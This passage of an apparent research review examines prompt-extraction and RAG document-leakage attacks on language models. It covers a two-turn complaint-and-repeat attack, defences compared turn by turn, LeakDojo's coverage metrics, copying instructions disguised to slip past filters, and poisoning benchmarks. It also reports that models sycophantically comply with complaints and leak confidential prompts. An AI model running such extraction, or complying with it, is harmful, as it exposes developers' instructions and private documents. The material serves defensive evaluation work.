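Adding the complaint to a repeated request raised the average by 39 points, from 47.2% to 86.5%. Making an earlier attempt raised it by 29 points, from 57.5% to 86.5%. The request matters too, since the complaint alone reached only 21.0%, even though it hints at what the attacker wants by mentioning the missing instructions.

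Much of the rise in leakage occurs without a complaint. In the third version, the requests on both turns came from the same list, yet leakage rose from 17.3% on the first turn to 47.2% on the second. A likely reason is that the first turn also contains a real question. When an attack failed, the models often just answered that question and ignored the rest. The second turn has no question, so the models can respond only to the request.

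Zhang and colleagues' earlier results support this. They sent GPT-4 requests with no question attached, each in a new conversation, and recovered 86.0% of the hidden prompts using the best guess from 15 requests. The Salesforce test got 1.6% from GPT-4 with one request attached to a question. The number of tries and the prompts also differ, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the attached question matters, but GPT-4 evidently could leak its prompt without first receiving a complaint.

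The table lacks the experiment that would settle this, in which the attacker asks an ordinary question first, then sends the plain request with no complaint or earlier attempt. If that caused leaks in 40% of conversations, most of the 47.2% would come from the request itself and little from repeating it.

The 39-point effect of the complaint is also uncertain because the requests with and without it differ in tone and phrasing. The plain requests came from the first-turn list, while those with a complaint came from a separate list, where three of the ten texts also flatter the model lavishly.

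Gemini leaked ten points less with the complaint than without it, and Claude 2.1 leaked seven points less. With 200 conversations in each version, these differences could be partly chance, but they make it unlikely that the complaint greatly increased leakage from either model.

### Does sycophancy explain the second turn?

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to tell users what they seem to want to hear, even at the cost of accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues argue that sycophancy and the repeated request together pull models away from their safety training. They rely on two studies. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants tested, and traced it partly to human raters who sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic answer to a correct one. In *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023),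 the same Salesforce group asked ten models questions with known answers and then expressed doubt about each reply. The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 17 points.

If the same tendency caused the leaks, models that change their answers easily should respond most to the complaint. The seven models that appear in both Salesforce studies don't follow this pattern. GPT-4 changed its answers 12.8% of the time and Command XL 14.7%, compared with 61.6% for Claude 1.3. Adding the complaint raised leakage by 78 percentage points for GPT-4 and 67 for Command XL, but 28 for Claude 1.3. This is evidence against a simple link, although Claude 1.3 had less room for a rise because it already leaked 72.5% of the time without the complaint, and seven models are too few to rule out a connection.

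The two kinds of challenge also differ in that a user who doubts a correct answer is wrong, while a user who complains that the assistant ignored part of a request may be right. A model that gives in to the first user accepts an error. In the full attack the complaint is usually accurate, because the first message asked for the instructions and most models didn't provide them. A model that apologises and supplies them is following an instruction it was never told to refuse. Leakage was lower when there had been no earlier request and the complaint was false, which fits this reading.

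Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) make a related objection to the whole field in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*. They note that researchers use "sycophancy" for several different behaviours, and that testing a model by questioning its answer doesn't separate sycophancy from an ordinary lack of robustness.

The sycophancy explanation is easier to defend in a looser form, in which a general habit of complying with complaints could produce both changed answers and leaks, even if the two don't rise and fall together across models. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 versions of small open models at different stages of training. Models trained only to predict text mostly kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason. Every version trained further as an assistant dropped its answers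 more often. When the objection named another answer, most of these assistants gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance with the objection, since a model that was weighing evidence should give up its firm answers less often.

Prompt leakage can also happen without any complaint, so sycophancy can't be a necessary cause. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) examined attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token influences the next one, in three open models. They compared successful and failed attempts to extract prompts that contained a secrecy instruction. In successful attempts, the models gave more weight to the attacker's request and less to the secrecy instruction from the first word of the answer onward, a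 pattern they call attention drift.

The pattern could be either a cause or an effect of the model's compliance. Their defence trains a few extra input vectors to draw attention back to the secrecy instruction. It reduced leakage, but the training also rewarded refusals directly, so the result doesn't show that attention alone made the difference.

### Defences by turn

Agarwal and colleagues tested seven defences that a developer can add without changing the model. Five alter the prompt by adding worked examples, telling the model to keep the contents secret, putting the user's message in a separate turn, placing it between two blocks of instructions, or marking the parts of the prompt with tags. The sixth makes the model answer in a fixed data format. The seventh, query rewriting, uses GPT-3.5 Turbo to rephrase each user message as a question about the domain before it reaches the target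 model.

Query rewriting cut first-turn leakage to about 0.3% for the commercial models and 1.3% for those with public weights. The first message contains a real question, so the rewriter keeps that and drops the rest. The second message contains only the complaint and the request, so the rewriter often passes on a tidier version of the request. An attacker who sent the request alone in the first message would probably get past the rewriter as often as this attack does in its second, so the low first-turn rate depends on the attack opening with a real question.

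The table shows second-turn leakage under some of the defences, rounded to whole percentages.

| Target model | No defence | Secrecy instruction | Query rewriting | Five prompt defences | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1.3 | 100 | 42 | 93 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude 2.1 | 70 | 9 | 51 | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 43 | 41 | 31 | 38 | 10 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 4 | 50 | 5 | 0 |
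| Command XL | 98 | 92 | 80 | 75 | 10 |
| Command R | 98 | 90 | 77 | 59 | 9 |
| Mistral 7B | 98 | 100 | 61 | 97 | 49 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 89 | 95 | 80 | 96 | 66 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 96 | 99 | 89 | 92 | 54 |

The secrecy instruction, which adds only 43 tokens to the prompt, cut GPT-4's second-turn leakage from nearly 100% to about 4% and GPT-3.5's to about 1%. It had almost no effect on Gemini and the two Command models, so an average across the commercial models describes none of them well. Models with public weights leaked slightly more with the instruction than without it.

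GPT-4 could protect its prompt through both messages when told to, so its 99.9% more accurately shows that it didn't treat the prompt as secret by default. A developer who read only the headline figure might conclude that it couldn't protect the prompt.

The five prompt defences together left average second-turn leakage at about 30% for the commercial models and 94% for the others. Adding the fixed data format and query rewriting reduced these averages to 5.3% and 59.8%, or 4.6% and 56.0% if Claude 1.3 and Mistral 7B are included. Neither the prompt changes nor the rewriter came close to these results alone, which is a good reason to combine defences that work in different ways.

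Some defences increased leakage. Worked examples raised Llama 2's first-turn leakage by 36 points, partly because the researchers counted a leaked example as a leaked document, so adding examples meant there was more text to leak. Tagging the parts of the prompt raised the commercial models' average leakage on both turns.

They also trained Phi-3-mini, a small open model from Microsoft, to refuse leakage requests, using more than 1,300 examples. Second-turn leakage after the training was 97.2%, compared with 95.5% before. But with all seven other defences, Phi-3-mini leaked only 0.2% of the time without this training. Publishing a model's weights therefore doesn't by itself make its prompt hard to protect, and the 59.8% average may have more to do with the particular models in it than with their weights being public.

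The paper reports how many tokens each defence uses, but not whether the assistant still answered ordinary questions well. This omission matters most for the rewriter, which changes what every honest user asks. Yang and colleagues measured both leakage and usefulness on three small open models. Four defences that only changed the prompt kept answers useful but leaked heavily. The two that replaced the system prompt with learned vectors stopped nearly all leaks, but usefulness fell from about 7 out of 10 to between 4 and 5. Query rewriting can also weaken security. In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that a rewriter designed to improve search helped attackers reach more of a document store.

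### Newer models

All ten targets date from 2024 or earlier, and there doesn't seem to be a published rerun of the two-turn test on newer models. The attack is also a fixed script of two messages, so the results can't show what a persistent attacker would achieve by sending a third message or by responding to the model's answer.

Models still tend to give in to users. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had a simulated user insist on a false belief for up to 25 turns. Within five turns, GPT-5.6 Terra had endorsed the belief or had never stated the correct position in 25% of cases, compared with 42% for Claude Sonnet 5, 50% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 51% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. By the end, the rates were 65% to 97%. The second message of the Salesforce attack might therefore still work on some current models. But *SPINE* tests facts and opinions, and the comparison with GPT-4 and Command XL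 shows how poorly such tests can predict leakage.

Yang and colleagues sent extraction requests to 1,200 public applications on six commercial platforms, and between 81% and 93.5% leaked on each platform. About 52% of the applications that leaked had instructions against it. Such instructions therefore often fail, but they may still reduce leakage, since Yang and colleagues don't report how common they were among the applications that didn't leak. Only 4.7% of the leaked prompts included material from a document collection. That figure can't be compared with the Salesforce rates for documents, since many of the applications may have had no documents to leak.

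Serpa and colleagues hid a random code in the system prompts of 363 models and tried to extract it. At least 272 of their 300 successes took only one message. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were among the models that leaked. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did, despite repeated attempts. This is good evidence that the best current models protect a secret much better than those of 2024 when a developer asks them to. It is weaker evidence about retrieved documents, because a model can refuse to mention a code, but a RAG assistant has to use its documents in every answer and decide how much of them to repeat.

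## Leakage from document stores over several turns: LeakDojo and a matched-conversation study

The Salesforce test kept the same two documents on both turns, but a deployed RAG system normally runs a new search for each message. An attacker can use this to copy the document store piece by piece.

### What a RAG system carries from turn to turn

Before anyone uses a RAG system, a program divides its documents into passages and computes an embedding for each one. When a message arrives, the retriever computes the message's embedding and fetches the passages with the most similar embeddings. Four things can make one turn depend on the turns before it:

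- The conversation history contains the earlier messages and answers. A system may pass all of it to the model, only the last few turns, or none.
- A rewriter, usually another language model, may turn the user's message into a better search query. It may need the history to work out what a word like "it" refers to.
- Passages from earlier searches may stay in the model's input, or the new ones may replace them.
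- Some systems have a memory, where they save notes for later turns or later conversations. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, point out that AI agents increasingly use RAG to manage their memory. The document store can then contain private details from earlier conversations.

Suppose a public library's assistant fetches two pages per turn, and a user asks three ordinary questions.

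| Turn | What the user asks | Query after rewriting | Pages fetched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the library lends seeds | Borrowing seeds | Seed collection, membership |
| 2 | What it costs | Cost of borrowing seeds | Seed collection, fees |
| 3 | Where the talk about them is | Location of the talk about seeds | Events, floor plan |

A tester could add the same extraction request to the first message in one trial and to the third message in another. The request in the first message could reveal only the pages on seeds and membership. The request in the third could reveal the events page and the floor plan, or all five pages if the assistant keeps earlier pages in its input. If the floor plan is the only confidential page, the first trial can't test whether the assistant leaks confidential information.

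The extraction request can also change the search. A request that mentions documents might lead the retriever to the library's page about printing documents. If the model receives only the rewritten message, the extraction request may never reach it. A tester who sees a harmless answer can't tell which of these happened without a record of each step.

### LeakDojo and the share of a store

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues published LeakDojo, a framework that lets a tester change one part of a RAG system while keeping the rest fixed. The tester can swap the model, the document store or the retriever, and can add a rewriter, a reranker (which reorders the fetched passages by relevance), a summariser (which keeps only the relevant parts), or filters on the input and output. LeakDojo also splits every attack into a search text, meant to make the retriever fetch passages the attacker hasn't seen,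 and an instruction to the model to copy those passages. The instruction stays the same throughout the attack.

The main experiments tested six published attacks on six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3, with four document stores. They also tested the attacks on eight more models with one of the stores. Each attack used 200 queries, and each query put five passages in the model's input, so an attack could extract at most 1,000 different passages.

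If $C_i$ is the set of passages that query $i$ fetches and $L_i$ is the set that the answer leaks, then for $N$ queries with $k$ passages each

$$\text{retrieval coverage} = \frac{\left|\bigcup_i C_i\right|}{kN} \qquad \text{cumulative leakage} = \frac{\left|\bigcup_i L_i\right|}{kN}$$

A passage counts as leaked if its ROUGE-L recall in the answer is above 0.5. Zhang and colleagues also report the share of queries that leak at least one passage, which other papers would call the attack success rate. This share can greatly overstate how much of the store leaks. When the DGEA attack was used against Gemini 3 Flash connected to a store of scientific papers, all 200 queries leaked at least one passage, but cumulative leakage was only 6.7%. The searches kept returning the same passages, so the attacker extracted only about 67 different ones.

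Cumulative leakage measures how efficiently an attack uses its queries, because it divides by the most that those queries could have obtained. The owner of the store also needs to know what share of the documents is gone. For a store $D$, that is

$$\text{store coverage} = \frac{\left|\bigcup_i L_i\right|}{|D|} = \text{cumulative leakage}\times\frac{kN}{|D|}$$

The two measures can rank the same results in nearly opposite orders. The table shows both measures for PoR, an attack that searches with keywords it collects as it runs, against Gemini 3 Flash. LeakDojo treats each document as one passage.

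| Store | Documents | Cumulative leakage (%) | Documents leaked | Store coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus (medical) | 3,633 | 50.1 | 501 | 13.8 |
| SciFact (scientific) | 5,183 | 52.5 | 525 | 10.1 |
| FiQA (financial) | 57,638 | 64.9 | 649 | 1.1 |
| Enron (company emails) | 577,401 | 88.3 | 883 | 0.15 |

The 88.3% for the Enron emails is the highest cumulative leakage in the main experiments, yet the attacker got less than 0.2% of the store. Even a perfect attack could have taken only 0.17% in 200 queries. An attacker can easily keep finding new documents in a large store, but needs many queries to extract them all.

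With enough queries, an attacker can extract most of a small document store. In a longer run of PoR, which seems to have used the medical store, coverage was 30.4% after 500 queries, 47.0% after 1,000 and 83.7% after 6,000. The last 1,000 queries added only 1.5 percentage points, since most searches by then returned documents the attacker already had. An attacker limited to 200 queries a day could send all 6,000 in a month, so a daily limit slows the theft but doesn't prevent it unless someone is watching for it.

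Store coverage also gives every document equal weight. If 20 emails in the Enron store were confidential, an attacker who extracted only those would have a coverage of 0.003%. A tester who knows which documents are sensitive can calculate coverage over only those.

### Searching and copying

Zhang and colleagues found that no attack was best in every setting. On the Enron store, the PoR attack's cumulative leakage fell from 88.3% to 6.8% when they replaced Gemini 3 Flash with DeepSeek-V3. RAG-Thief reached 64.4% against DeepSeek-V3 but only 3.3% against GPT-5.1.

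Most of the variation in leakage between models came from whether they followed the instruction to copy. The TGTB attack reached 83% to 87% retrieval coverage on the Enron store with all six models, but the share of queries that caused a leak ranged from 0.2% for DeepSeek-V3 to 88.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. Retrieval coverage accounted for more of the variation between stores.

Cumulative leakage is approximately the share of queries that leak multiplied by retrieval coverage. For TGTB against Gemini 3 Flash on the Enron store, the product is 0.885 × 0.874, or 77%, compared with a measured 72.3%. The product can be too high because an answer may copy only some of its five passages. It can also be too low because a passage fetched by several searches has several chances to leak. For the same attack against Qwen3 8B on the scientific store, the product is 15%, compared with a measured 18.8%.

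Zhang and colleagues tested whether the two parts of an attack work separately by pairing every attack's search method with every attack's instruction and running the 36 combinations against Qwen3 8B. The best combination used PoR's searches with another attack's instruction and reached 63.2%, compared with 56.3% for PoR as published. A benchmark that runs only complete published attacks can therefore underestimate what their parts could do in other combinations.

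An attack's rank also depends on what the attacker knows about the retriever. DGEA had the lowest retrieval coverage in nearly every LeakDojo test, usually below 18%. But when Qi and colleagues compared an overlapping set of six attacks on four stores, DGEA had the highest average on a similar measure, 60.9%. The likely reason, they suggest, is that DGEA works well only if the retriever uses the same embedding model that the attack uses to design its searches. LeakDojo's attacker doesn't know how the system works.

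A similarity threshold may have contributed as well. LeakDojo's retriever discards passages that aren't similar enough to the query, and when Qi and colleagues added such a threshold, DGEA's rate fell from 60.9% to 24.0%. The rate for IKEA, which asks natural-sounding questions, rose from 24.5% to 31.3%. Qi and colleagues divide by the number of passages the system fetched, so the rate can rise when the threshold removes mostly repeats, even if IKEA reaches no more of the store. Reporting the number of different passages alongside the rate would prevent this confusion.

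In LeakDojo, models that follow instructions better tended to leak more. The share of queries that leaked had a correlation of 0.58 with scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following. The published p-value implies a sample of about 13 models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from just above zero to about 0.86.

LeakDojo's attacks last 200 rounds, but the paper describes a system in which the model receives only the current query and the newly fetched passages each round. The attacks therefore don't test a long conversation, although the attacker uses earlier answers to choose the next search.

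### Retrieval, history and leaked training data

Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, did vary the conversation history, but they measured leakage of personal details that a model had memorised from its training data. A model can repeat such details whatever the document store contains. Earlier work had found that adding retrieval reduced this leakage in single exchanges, and Khaderi and colleagues tested whether the reduction lasts over ten turns.

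The researchers used GPT-J-6B, Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B, which were all trained on The Pile, a public collection of text that includes emails from the energy company Enron. The store contained Wikipedia passages and none of the Enron email addresses or phone numbers the researchers were looking for, so any that appeared in an answer couldn't have come from the store.

Some details could still have come from the attacker, because one type of attack opened with a piece of a real Enron email. The researchers counted a detail only if it wasn't in the model's input at that turn and the model hadn't already produced it in the conversation. In the main experiment, between 29% and 53% of all matches were already in the input, so a simple search for real addresses would have greatly overstated the leak.

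To isolate the effect of retrieval, they ran 200 conversations with it and 200 without. Each pair started with the same random seed and followed the same script. The amplification factor is

$$\text{AF} = \frac{\text{average disclosure with retrieval}}{\text{average disclosure without retrieval}}$$

where disclosure is the number of different contact details a conversation reveals. A factor of 0.5 means that retrieval halved the leak, and a factor above 1 would mean that retrieval made it worse. Three attacks built up context over several turns: one asked about a named person, one asked for more records in a given format, and one tried to steer the search first. The table shows the average factor over three sets of random seeds.

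| Attack | GPT-J-6B | Pythia-6.9B | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity priming | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Format injection | 1.02 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Retrieval priming | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.34 |

Eight of the nine factors are below 1, and the ninth is almost exactly 1. Counting each set of seeds separately gives 27 results, of which 19 have a 95% confidence interval entirely below 1 and none has one entirely above 1. Retrieval therefore didn't amplify these attacks, even the one designed to exploit it.

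This finding doesn't mean retrieval protects a document store. Without retrieval the store can't leak, so the same ratio for store documents would have a denominator of zero.

Retrieval also seems to explain little of the reduction in leakage. Khaderi and colleagues replaced the fetched passages with random Wikipedia passages of the same length. When the system cleared its history after every turn, the random passages produced 91% to 99.5% of the reduction, so almost any extra text would apparently have had a similar effect. When the system kept the full history, they produced 47% to 78%, but the results were too noisy to separate the effect of relevant passages from that of extra text.

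The history had a large effect of its own. The next table gives the average number of details per conversation for a simpler attack that sent a fixed series of prompts.

| Model | No retrieval, history cleared | No retrieval, full history | Retrieval, history cleared | Retrieval, full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.68 | 1.77 | 0.29 | 1.09 |
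| Pythia-12B | 1.87 | 1.57 | 0.33 | 1.16 |

With retrieval on, keeping the full history multiplied disclosure by 3.6 to 4.9. Keeping one previous turn had about the same effect as keeping all of them. An audit that sends each prompt in a new conversation would therefore have missed most of the leak. The amplification factor also depends on the history. For this attack, it works out at 0.17 to 0.26 with a cleared history and 0.62 to 0.74 with a full one.

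Some of the counted details may be correct guesses, since many Enron addresses consist of a first and last name. But excluding the addresses that a model could have built from visible words hardly changed the effect of history. An attacker would also struggle to pick out the real details, because only 18% to 28% of the new email addresses the models produced were in the Enron data.

The researchers chose the three models because their training data is public. The models are small, old and not trained for chat, so current assistants may behave quite differently. The study's methods are easier to apply to other systems than its numbers.

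### Signs of an attempt before the answer

A leakage test normally scores only the answer, so it can't distinguish a model that detected an attack and refused from one that never detected it. Earlier studies looked for signs of an attack in a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes between input and output, but the software that runs large models doesn't always give access to them. In *The Model's Tell*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) found a signal that is easier to get. Several of them also worked on LeakDojo.

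LeakGauge adds a short sentence after the user's message, announcing that the model is about to disclose its context. Without having the model generate any text, the software reads the probability the model assigns to each token of that sentence, and a tiny classifier turns these probabilities into a risk score. An attack changes the probabilities because it makes the announcement either more or less natural as a continuation.

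On 11 models, the score ranked a random attack above a random ordinary message at least 94.4% of the time, even when both the attack and the protected text were new to the classifier. A version that used the opening words of the protected text instead of the announcement did worse in most tests. When the researchers translated the protected text into Japanese, that version fell to 64.7%, while the version using the announcement still reached 98.3%. The signal therefore seems to depend more on the act of disclosure than on the particular words disclosed.

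An experiment on Llama 3.1 8B connects the risk score to the model's internal state. The researchers compared hidden states before answers that leaked with those before answers that didn't, then shifted the model's hidden states along the difference. Shifting them towards leakage generally raised both the risk score and the amount of protected text in the answers, and shifting them the other way lowered both.

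LeakGauge detects attempted attacks but doesn't predict which ones will cause leaks. Its training examples label every attack as positive, whether or not it works. It could help a tester see whether a failed attack had any detectable effect on the model, but the published tests use single messages and don't track scores across a conversation.

As a live filter, it caught 96.3% of attacks at a setting that also flagged 5% of ordinary messages. If 10 messages in 10,000 were attacks, it would flag nearly all 10 along with about 500 harmless ones, so blocking every flagged message would mostly affect ordinary customers.

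### Designing a repeatable test

A tester comparing two models should keep everything the retriever uses the same, including the documents, how they are divided into passages, the embedding model and the search settings. Qi and colleagues found that dividing the same records into fixed-length pieces lowered the measured leakage for every attack, while storing them as short statements of fact raised it. A company that reorganises its store between two audits could wrongly attribute the resulting drop in leakage to a safer model.

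Tests also need several fixed random seeds. Zhang and colleagues ran PoR at five temperatures and describe the effect as small, but cumulative leakage varied between 39.4% and 56.5% with no clear trend. PoR bases each search on earlier answers, so a small early change can alter the rest of the attack. In the study by Khaderi and colleagues, the amplification factor for format injection on GPT-J-6B ranged from 0.85 to 1.34 across seeds, so a single run could have supported either conclusion about retrieval.

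For each turn, the tester should record the user's message, the rewritten query, which passages were fetched, the history and memory that the model received, and the answer. The tester has to clear the history and any saved memory between trials. Otherwise a passage from one trial could appear in the next, and the result would depend on the order of the trials. If the real product keeps memory between conversations, the tester should test that separately by planting a harmless secret in one conversation and looking for it in another.

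Every attack also needs the same query budget, but token use can still differ. With Qwen3 8B on the scientific store, RAG-Thief used about 584,000 output tokens, while PoR used about 15,000 and leaked more.

Two control runs help to explain a leak. In the single-turn control, the tester sends the same messages in separate conversations to measure how much the history adds. In the retrieval-off control, the tester disconnects the store, so any store text that still appears must come from the model's training or from chance. This second control matters when the documents are public. LeakDojo uses the Enron emails as its private store, but GPT-J and Pythia were trained on them, and newer models may have been too. Memorised emails are unlikely to explain much of LeakDojo's leakage because its threshold for a match is high, but a retrieval-off run would settle the question.

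With the full record, a tester can follow one document through the system and find where an attack failed:

1. Did the rewriter keep the attacker's search terms and request?
2. Did the retriever fetch the document?
3. Did the reranker and summariser leave it in the model's input?
4. Did the model copy it?
5. Did the output filter let the answer through?

The first "no" identifies the part that stopped the leak in that trial. To find out whether that part generally protects the store, the tester has to replace or remove it and rerun the same trials, because a part's effect can vary, as LeakDojo found with the rewriter. On the medical store, adding a rewriter raised retrieval coverage from about 52% to 69%, but leakage hardly changed for most of the models, so a rewriter can help an attacker search without helping them get the model to copy what was retrieved. On the scientific store, adding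 one slightly lowered retrieval coverage.

Defences need to be tested on the same ordinary questions with and without the defence, because a system can always leak less by doing less. *PRA-RAG* (2026), which proposes a defence against planted documents, makes this point about blanket refusals. LeakDojo's summariser cut cumulative leakage for Gemma 3 27B on the scientific store from 20.2% to 0.9%, but the model's faithfulness score, which measures how well its answers stick to the fetched documents, fell from 86.4 to 41.4. Qi and colleagues found that a strict similarity threshold stopped nearly all the attacks but also removed many passages that honest users needed.

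Zhang and colleagues found that systems with more faithful answers leaked more, and concluded that faithfulness and security conflict. The summariser may account for part of this correlation because it lowers both faithfulness and leakage. An answer can also be faithful without copying whole passages.

In another LeakDojo test, a language model that screened incoming messages cut the leakage from the existing attacks to 2% or less. Zhang and colleagues then disguised the copying instruction as an ordinary task, and leakage rose to between 11% and 60%, depending on the attack. Adding an output filter that blocked near-copies reduced it to between 3% and 30%.

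Zhang and colleagues tested a modified version of IKEA. The original attack asks natural questions and never requests a copy, but they added a copying instruction so that they could score it like the other attacks. Their filter stopped this version almost completely. Qi and colleagues tested IKEA without such an instruction and found a similar filter ineffective.

### Poisoned documents

Attackers can also add documents to a store to make the system give false answers, and benchmarks of these poisoning attacks have some of the same problems. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared 13 attacks and seven defences, and found that attacks that worked well on five standard question sets did much worse on expanded versions. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, ran each question with clean and poisoned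 documents, and with and without a defence. In one test, the defence TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 responses but introduced it into 20 others, so the total stayed at 60 out of 100. That count came from a string search, and many of the 20 new responses mentioned the false answer only to question or reject it. When a judge model assessed the responses, the number endorsing the false answer fell from 35 to 11. The choice of poisoned documents can also make a defence look better than it is. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, reviewed 21 evaluations of defences and found that at least eight used poisoned documents containing the exact question the attacker was targeting, which makes them easy to spot. When they deleted only that question from the documents in one published set, the share of documents missed by their version of the filter RAGuard rose from 19%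 to 76%, while the search still retrieved 93% of them. Twelve of the 21 evaluations didn't report how many genuine documents the defence blocked at the setting it used.
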